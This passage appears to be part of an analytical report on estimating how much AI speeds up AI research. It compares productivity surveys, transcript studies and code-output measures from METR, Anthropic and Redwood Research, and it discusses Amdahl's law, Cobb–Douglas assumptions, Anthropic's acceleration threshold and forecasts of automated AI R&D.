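| METR, transcripts | 7 | January 2026 | 1.5 to 13 | Estimated time saved on AI-assisted tasks |
| Anthropic, Opus 4.6 survey | 16 | Early 2026 | 2 (median) | Self-reported productivity |
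| METR, technical workers | 349 | February–April 2026 | 1.4 to 2 for value, 3 for speed (medians) | Self-report |
| Anthropic, Mythos Preview survey | About 130 | 2026 | About 4 on average | Self-reported productivity |

Part of the rise down the table comes from better models, but the rows also measure different things. Speed is how much faster people finish the tasks they do, while value is how much more their work is worth to their team. The two measures differ when minor tasks take so little effort with AI that people start doing them.

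For example, a researcher used to spend four hours a day coding and four in meetings, and AI makes her coding four times as fast. If she writes the same amount of code as before, her eight hours of work now take five, an uplift of 1.6. If she still codes for four hours a day, she produces code that would once have taken 16 hours. Including meetings, she does 20 hours of work in eight, an uplift of 2.5. Which figure is closer to the truth depends on whether the extra code is worth having.

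Anthropic's 2025 survey gives some idea of how large this effect could be. Staff said they used Claude in 59% of their work and that 27% of this assisted work would not have happened otherwise. This extra work included useful experiments and optional additions such as interactive charts. If both percentages describe shares of output, it made up about 16% of what staff produced. If it had no value, the reported uplift would fall from 1.5 to about 1.26. If the 1.5 is right, the true uplift lies between these two figures.

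Anthropic points out that engineers also merged 67% more pull requests per day after it adopted Claude Code, which roughly matches the reported gain. But a count of code changes includes the same extra work, so it doesn't measure how much that work was worth. The survey also wasn't anonymous, and Anthropic acknowledges that staff may have exaggerated the benefits of their employer's product. About half the respondents answered posts on internal message channels, and enthusiasts may have been more likely to do so. The researchers contacted 207 people directly, and 31% replied.

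METR designed its survey of 349 technical workers to separate value from speed. It asked about value in several ways, including how long equally valuable work would have taken without AI, and how many copies of themselves, working without AI, their team would have to hire to replace them. The median answers for value were well below the median of 3 for speed, as METR had expected.

Even the lower figures may be too high. Respondents estimated on average that AI had raised the value of their work by a factor of 1.3 in March 2025, midway through the experiment in which it slowed developers down. Both results could be correct because the two groups did different work, but the developers in that experiment would have given a similarly high estimate. METR examined seven people who claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more questions. It found public work by only two of them and was confident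 that both had overstated the gain. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed took part, and those with a strong interest in AI were probably more likely to reply.

METR's own staff reported the smallest gains of any group. They knew about the 2025 experiment, and METR leans towards thinking this made their answers more realistic, although they may have overcorrected or had work less suited to AI. A company could test the effect of knowing about the experiment by describing it to a random half of its staff before asking everyone to estimate their gains. A large difference between the halves would show that such estimates are easily swayed.

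In its transcript study, METR tried to avoid asking people. It took 5,305 Claude Code transcripts from seven of its technical staff and had an AI model estimate how long an experienced engineer would have needed for the successful work in each. It then divided this estimate by the time the staff had spent, counting every ten-minute period in which they typed at least one message. The person with the highest ratio usually had more than two agents running at once, while most of the others ran little more than one.

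METR treats the ratios, from about 1.5 to 13, as a soft upper limit on uplift. The ratios exclude everything people did without Claude Code and count in full tasks that nobody would have done by hand. The AI model's estimates were usually within a factor of two or three of human ones, but METR could check only 34 of the model's estimates, and most of those were too high. Time spent silently reading an agent's code didn't count as work unless the person typed something in the same ten minutes. Several staff members estimated their own savings day by day, and all their figures were below the calculated ones. The calculated figures were probably inflated, so this doesn't show that the staff underestimated their savings.

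Anthropic's figure of about 4 is the hardest to interpret. METR describes the source as a poll of 130 people on Slack, a workplace messaging service. The Next Web reports on what is probably the same poll and says the median respondent claimed about four times as much output. Anthropic has also reported an eightfold rise in code per engineer, but METR (2026) calculates that this is consistent with coding being anywhere from about four to more than 20 times as fast.

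Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* criticizes Anthropic for not publishing the question behind its fourfold productivity figure. The figure could mean that last week's tasks would have taken four times as long without AI. It could also mean that AI is as useful as having every technical employee do everything four times as fast, including meetings and thinking, which is a much stronger claim. Redwood Research guesses, with low confidence, that the uplift in this stronger sense is about 1.55x.

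Chance can't explain the gap between 1.55 and 4. If two thirds of the 130 answers fell between 2 and 8, the 95% interval for the average would be only about 3.5 to 4.5. The disagreement is about what the question meant and whether people could answer it, so asking more staff the same question wouldn't resolve it. Redwood Research would like an outside body to survey employees, managers and leaders at several companies, using precise definitions. METR recommends asking about value instead of speed, and asking managers or people who study productivity about the staff as a whole. Managers may judge their teams' output more soberly than the teams do, though at an AI company they too have reasons to believe in the product.

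### Would a chance device help?

Randomized response and list experiments protect people who would otherwise hide something, but they don't prevent sincere mistakes. The developers who wrongly thought AI had sped them up would have made the same mistake under either method, so these methods can't correct estimates of uplift.

They could help with judgment. A company might ask its researchers: "In the last month, did you approve an experiment, training run or code change on an AI system's recommendation without checking the reasons yourself?" An honest yes could damage a researcher's reputation. The table shows the standard errors for the same survey designs used for the 1,000 invented reviewers, assuming that 30% of staff had done this and everyone followed the instructions.

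| People asked | Direct question | Forced response | Crosswise design | List experiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 11.5 points | 18 points | 24.5 points | 53 points |
| 132 | 4 points | 6.3 points | 8.5 points | 18 points |

With 16 people, none of the indirect methods is usable. In the crosswise design, one person switching from "same" to "different" would move the estimate by 12.5 percentage points. A direct question would be more accurate unless about four in five of the people with something to admit denied it. The 95% interval from a list experiment would cover every prevalence from 0% to 100%.

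With 132 people, the crosswise design is more accurate than a direct question if more than about a quarter of the people who should answer yes to the direct question would falsely answer no. That is plausible for a question this awkward, but the estimate would still be rough, with a typical interval from 13% to 47%. Even if the 132 were a whole department, so that a direct question had no sampling error, the harmless question in the crosswise design would still leave a standard error of 7.5 points.

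A list experiment isn't worth running at either size. Forced response is more precise, but careful researchers may well refuse to give a forced "yes" to this question.

Surveying several companies together is more promising. Five companies with 200 research staff each could supply 1,000 people, enough for a crosswise survey to give an interval of about 24% to 36%, or somewhat wider after correcting for random answers. An outside body would have to run the survey and publish only the combined result, which wouldn't show which company had the problem. This arrangement fits Chan and colleagues' proposal for industry-wide reporting.

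A chance device would have prevented one of the faults in the Opus 4.6 survey, because Anthropic couldn't have identified the five people who gave unwelcome answers. An anonymous survey run by outsiders would also have prevented it without adding noise, so it is the better choice for a group of 16.

The most important decisions involve too few people for any of these methods to work. If ten people decide whether to launch a large training run, the company would learn more by having them record AI's part in the decision when they sign off. Two of them could fill in the record separately, and an outside reviewer could compare their accounts with their AI chat transcripts.

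## From usage estimates to forecasts of automated AI research

Forecasters want to know when AI will do most of the work of AI research, and how fast the field will move once it does. To forecast this from a count of AI users, they need to know how much of people's work AI has taken over, how much faster it does that work, how much this speeds up the work as a whole, and how that affects the pace of progress. Each step adds an assumption, and forecasters disagree most about the last step.

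### From users to speed

Let f be the share of a group's working time, before AI, that went on tasks people now hand over to it, and let k be the factor by which AI speeds up those tasks. Work that used to take one hour now takes 1 − f hours for the untouched tasks and f/k hours for the rest, so the speed-up of all the work is

1 / ((1 − f) + f/k).

Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. For the earlier researcher who spent half her day coding, f is 50% and k is 4, which again gives a speed-up of 1.6. Even if AI wrote her code instantly, her speed-up could not exceed 2, because her meetings would take as long as before.

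The share of people who use AI puts only loose limits on f. If the 300 AI users among the 1,000 invented reviewers handed over all their reviewing and AI did it five times as fast, f would be 30% and the speed-up 1.32. But AI wrote only 5% of the text. If the share of reviewing time handed over was also 5%, the speed-up would be 1.04.

Researchers also have to measure f using the hours tasks took before AI. Suppose AI has taken over 80% of a team's former work and does it 50 times as fast. Work that used to take 100 hours now takes 20 hours without AI and 1.6 hours with it. Time-tracking software would show people spending 7% of their hours on AI-assisted tasks. Using 7% as f in the formula would give a speed-up of 1.08, but the true figure is 4.6.

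### What a ten-point error does

The same error in f can be trivial or serious, depending on how much work people have already handed over.

| Share of work handed over (f) | Speed-up if k = 5 | Speed-up if k = 50 |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.19 | 1.24 |
| 30% | 1.32 | 1.42 |
| 80% | 2.8 | 4.6 |
| 90% | 3.6 | 8.5 |
| 95% | 4.2 | 14.5 |

If k is 5 and a survey finds 20% when the true figure is 30%, the estimated speed-up is 1.19 instead of 1.32, about a tenth too low. If k is 50 and the survey finds 80% when the true figure is 90%, the estimate is 4.6 instead of 8.5, almost half too low. The error is larger near full automation because nearly all the remaining time goes to work that AI doesn't do, and the survey puts that work's share at 20% instead of 10%.

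For small errors, the percentage error in the speed-up is roughly the error in f multiplied by the speed-up itself and by (1 − 1/k). A survey with a fixed error in f therefore gives a less precise estimate of the speed-up as automation advances. A crosswise survey of 1,000 people has a standard error of about 3 points. With that error, an estimate of 90% has an interval from 84% to 96%, and if k is 50, the speed-up could be from 5.7 to 17.

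Errors in k matter much less at that stage. With f at 90%, doubling k from 50 to 100 raises the speed-up only from 8.5 to 9.2. A company close to full automation would do better to list the tasks that people still do and time them.

### Eight times as much code

The formula assumes that tasks cannot replace one another, so every project needs the same mix of coding, thinking and meetings as before. In practice, a researcher who can code with little effort may run ten quick experiments instead of spending a week deciding which one to run.

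Economists often make a middle assumption, called Cobb–Douglas, under which people keep dividing their time as before and the speed-up is k raised to the power f. For the researcher who codes four times as fast, it gives a speed-up of 2 instead of 1.6. With f at 80% and k at 50, it gives 23 instead of 4.6. Changing the assumption alters that second result fivefold, far more than a ten-point error in f does.

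Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, applied this reasoning to the eightfold rise in merged code per contributor at Anthropic between 2021–2024 and the second quarter of 2026. Kwa calculated the labor uplift, which is how many times faster researchers without AI would have to do everything to achieve as much. The calculation assumes that researchers used to spend half their time coding, that AI helps with nothing else, and that a line of code is worth as much as it used to be. Under the Cobb–Douglas assumption, the uplift is 8 to the power 0.5, or 2.83.

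The result barely changes if coding can replace other work more or less easily than under Cobb–Douglas. Economists measure this ease with the elasticity of substitution, which is 1 under Cobb–Douglas and zero when tasks can't replace one another.

| Elasticity of substitution | Speed-up on coding | Share of time now spent coding | Labor uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23 | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8 | 50% | 2.83 |
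| 2 | 4.8 | 83% | 2.91 |

If code is a poor replacement for other work, researchers shift their time from coding to that work, so only an enormous coding speed-up could produce eight times as much code. If code is a good replacement, they spend most of the day coding, and a much smaller speed-up is enough. The two effects almost cancel out when code output has risen about eightfold.

With an elasticity of zero, code output could at most double, because the other half of researchers' work couldn't keep up with any more code. Kwa infers from this that coding must be able to replace other work to some extent. A skeptic could equally conclude that much of the new code isn't worth having.

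The result depends far more on the share of time that researchers used to spend coding. Kwa assumed one half, which was roughly the median of what people said was reasonable, and notes that a fuller analysis should vary it. The uplift is exactly 2 if the share was a third, and 4.3 if it was 70%. Kwa also tried a version in which AI speeds up important code less than unimportant code, and got an uplift between 2.3 and 2.7.

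Some of Kwa's colleagues at METR disagree with the conclusion. One of them, Nate Rush, argues that no single measure can settle the question. If AI writes 1.5 times as many lines for the same function, and about half the code has very little value, the real increase is closer to 2.5-fold than eightfold. The Cobb–Douglas formula then gives an uplift of 1.6. Rush also questions which group of people the figure describes.

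Kwa takes the first of these problems, wordier code, seriously. In METR's early-2025 experiment, ten developers wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines on tasks where they could use AI as on tasks where they couldn't. Correcting for the middle of that range brings the uplift down to about 2. But code per person at Anthropic was 2.5 times the old level in late 2025, 5.8 times in early 2026 and eight times in the next quarter. AI already wrote most of the code at the start of that period, so wordier code can't easily explain the later growth.

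The possibility that some of the code has little value is harder to rule out. Kwa describes METR staff doing things they would never have done by hand, such as generating a diagram of every dependency in a project or redoing all its statistics for one quick check. People may also spend more time coding because it has become fun. Kwa still considers an uplift below 2 unlikely and estimates it at about 2.5.

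That estimate is reasonable, but it depends on the value of code that nobody outside Anthropic can inspect. The company could narrow the range by having a model strip every unneeded line from samples of old and new code, then comparing how much remains. It could also check how much of the new code its researchers ever used.

### From faster researchers to faster progress

Researchers need computing power to test their ideas, and faster coding does not supply more of it. Brinsa (2026) points out in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that an experiment set up in an afternoon can still have to wait for a training run.

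Kwa uses a rule from Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, in which research speed is roughly the labor uplift to the power 0.55, multiplied by the growth in computing power to the power 0.45. If computing power stays the same, an uplift of 2.83 makes research 1.77 times as fast, and doubling research speed requires an uplift of 3.5. This may explain why Anthropic could say in April 2026 that AI had fallen "well short" of doubling the pace of its progress while Kwa put the labor uplift above 2.

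Ajeya Cotra works at METR but did not take part in its assessment of Anthropic. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), she argues that doubling the pace takes more than that. Models improve through better algorithms and larger training runs. If each used to supply half the growth, and training runs keep growing at the old rate, algorithms have to improve three times as fast to double the total. Cotra allows for a factor of 2 to 3.

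Finding better algorithms takes both researchers and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, making progress 2 to 3 times faster requires a labor uplift of the square of that factor, or 4 to 9. Ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so the uplift has to keep growing to maintain the faster pace. Cotra thinks it might have to be about 10 after several months.

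Others have produced very different figures. Redwood Research gave its own estimate when it criticized Anthropic's fourfold productivity claim, along with what it understood a model from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, to imply. Anthropic said in the spring that doubling progress would take roughly ten times the uplift it observed, which would be about a 40-fold uplift if it meant the fourfold figure.

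| Source | Labor uplift needed to double the pace of progress |
|---|---|
| Kwa, using Greenblatt's rule | 3.5 |
| Redwood Research | About 5 |
| AI Futures Project's model, according to Redwood Research | About 8 |
| Cotra | 4 to 9 at first, perhaps 10 later |
| Anthropic, spring 2026 | About 40 |

These differences determine what a fourfold gain would mean. If it were a true labor uplift, research would be 2.1 times as fast under the rule Kwa uses, and progress would be 1.75 times as fast under Redwood Research's later model. By Anthropic's estimate, the company would still be far from doubling its pace of progress.

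Anthropic's figure is the hardest to defend. If progress follows a rule of the same form as Greenblatt's, a required uplift of 40 implies that doubling every researcher's speed would raise the pace by only 14%. Redwood Research suspected that Anthropic was treating its staff's answers as a loose impression rather than as a labor uplift. That would make the figure less strange, but then the fourfold gain shouldn't be used in any of these calculations.

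Redwood Research said that a true fourfold uplift would cut its median forecast of the time until coding is automated from about four years to 1.3 years. Most of the change would come from learning that existing models were already much closer to automating the work than Redwood Research had thought, and little would come from faster progress.

### Measuring results instead

A forecaster can skip most of these steps by measuring how fast the models improve. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) does this with internal data. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff spent eleven weeks on the work, conducted about 15 interviews and examined records of test scores, computing power, headcount and AI use.

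Most of METR's team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. This conclusion covers only well-specified tasks, whose results people or software can grade. METR said it would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines results from many benchmarks. Since October 2025, the score has risen about 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Brinsa explains that this interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 under other assumptions about task difficulty. METR found that most of these assumptions fit the data about equally well.

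When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports two possible explanations. The scores of Anthropic's earlier models may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do.

Anthropic's progress was relatively slow before late 2025, so comparing later progress with that period could make an ordinary recovery look like an acceleration. The faster trend continued in unreleased models, which made a lasting change more plausible. But the benchmarks are running out of difficult questions, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, warn that these capabilities are becoming harder to measure in public models too.

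Measuring results avoids estimating f, k or the value of code, but it doesn't show what caused the change. METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute, the computing power used to train models. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, although other factors probably played a large part in late 2025. If the pace has doubled and AI accounted for 80% of the increase, then without AI Anthropic would be moving at about 1.2 times its old pace.

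The 80% figure is a judgment, and Anthropic's own staff disagreed on how much of the speed-up came from AI. One said hiring was probably the biggest factor. Another told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now try far more.

In informal polls on Slack, staff said that the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their work. METR treated this as very loose evidence. Cotra notes that it fits surprisingly well with the tenfold uplift that might be needed to double the pace. The match is weak support because neither figure is precise and staff elsewhere have greatly overestimated how much AI helps them.

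Usage data could provide a better test. If tasks can't replace one another, a tenfold uplift is possible only if people have handed over at least 90% of their former work to AI. If records showed that staff still spent as many hours as before on 30% of that work, the formula would limit the uplift to 3.3. A tenfold uplift would then mean that either tasks replace one another quite easily or much of the acceleration has another cause.

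Outsiders can't run that test. METR says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks, to avoid helping competitors. METR chose its own methods and took no payment apart from free use of Anthropic's models, so its judgment deserves more weight than a company's account of itself. But the public benchmark evidence is also consistent with a pace barely above the old one.

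### An estimate beside the threshold

According to Cotra, under the version of Anthropic's safety policy in force since July 2026, the company reaches a threshold when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much. AI must also be a plausible cause of the increase, as opposed to more computing power or other inputs.

In a risk report published in August 2026, Anthropic described its research as significantly faster with AI but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). METR also read a private version of the report. Brinsa reports that the private version's central estimate was an acceleration factor just below 2, and that Anthropic thought this was more likely to be too high than too low. Anthropic also wrote in the private version that its overall acceleration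 had plausibly exceeded 2. METR calculated from the private version's figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97.

No available method can distinguish 1.97 from 2. If the indicator was as uncertain as METR's benchmark estimate, there was a little under a 50% chance that the true figure was above 2. To be 95% sure the pace was still below 2, Anthropic would have needed an estimate of about 1.5 or less.

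METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, quote METR's finding that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration." "Not yet by a factor of 2" was a defensible reading of the central estimate, but "about 2, and possibly more" would have been just as short and would have shown how close that estimate was to the threshold.

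In early November, Anthropic told investors that it might be about to meet the threshold. On November 10, it said in an amended securities filing that it had met it. It based this conclusion on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on its measurements of current models, which had left the question open.

A threshold for AI's contribution can also miss much of the speedup in research. Kwa calculates that if computing power grew eightfold in two years while the labor uplift reached 3.5, research would move about five times as fast, but AI's contribution alone would only double the pace.

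### What forecasting models use

The AI Futures Project's model combines research labor and computing power, so it needs an estimate of how much AI adds to the labor. Redwood Research uses a simplified version to convert labor uplift into a pace of progress. METR has published another of Kwa's models, which has only eight parameters and forecasts when AI will automate AI development. Errors in the estimated uplift, or in how much computing power matters, cause errors in the results of such models.

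The writer Benjamin Todd based his forecast on something closer to a usage estimate. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Todd extrapolated Anthropic's internal data on the automation of its research. By this extrapolation, Claude would lead that research by mid-2027, and nearly full automation would be plausible by the end of that year.

A measurement error affects a forecast date less than it affects an estimated speed-up. Suppose the ratio of automated to unautomated work doubles every three months. AI would then be doing 99% of the work in about 14 months if it starts at 80% (a ratio of 4 to 1), or in about ten and a half months if it starts at 90% (9 to 1). The ten-point error that almost halved the speed-up moves the date by only three and a half months. The assumption that the ratio keeps doubling is much more doubtful than either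 starting point, since the last tasks may be the hardest to automate.

Cotra starts from the pace of progress instead. If faster research produces better models, which speed up research further, extrapolating METR's result leads to superintelligence within a year, though Cotra calls this extrapolation naive. METR found no bottleneck that would clearly prevent further acceleration, but Anthropic redacted the analysis behind that finding. Chan and Huamani report METR's understanding that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help, although researchers described early signs that it soon might.

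Forecasts based on uplift have a mixed record. Mowshowitz reports that Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year. In the spring, Redwood Research guessed a labor uplift of 1.55, which Greenblatt's rule converts to a speed-up of 1.27, within that range. METR's central estimate for October was 2. Redwood Research's guess may have been right at the time, since better models arrived in between and METR attributes part of the acceleration to other causes. Still, the gap is a good reason to check any uplift-based forecast against measured results before extending it by several years.

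### What papers and reviews add

None of these forecasts starts from the share of papers or reviews that involve AI. Estimates of that share mostly detect help with writing, which takes up a small part of a researcher's time. Suppose writing takes 10% of that time and AI makes it five times as fast. If the share of researchers who use AI this way rises from 30% to 90%, f rises from 3% to 9% and the overall speed-up from 1.02 to 1.08. Even if AI did all the writing instantly, research would go only 1.11 times as fast.

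The share of AI-assisted papers is also close to its maximum in some fields. In astronomy it is an estimated 87%, so it can rise by at most 13 points, but the amount of work AI does for each author could still grow many times over. A forecaster who tracked only this share might see it level off while AI began to take over the research itself.

Estimates from text show how widely and how quickly AI use has spread. Surveys would have missed some of that spread, and declarations of AI use would have missed nearly all of it. The estimates help answer questions about the whole field, such as whether researchers at universities and smaller companies use AI as much as those at the leading companies. If they do, a forecaster has less reason to assume that only a few companies will benefit from better tools. But two groups with the same share of AI-assisted papers can differ greatly in what other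 work they give to AI and in how good their models are.

Text estimates reveal very little about AI use at the leading companies, which keep much of their most valuable research private and give their staff new models before the public. METR could date one unreleased model only by the day most Anthropic employees got access to it. When a paper appears months later, its text may show that AI polished the prose, but not whether AI chose the experiment.
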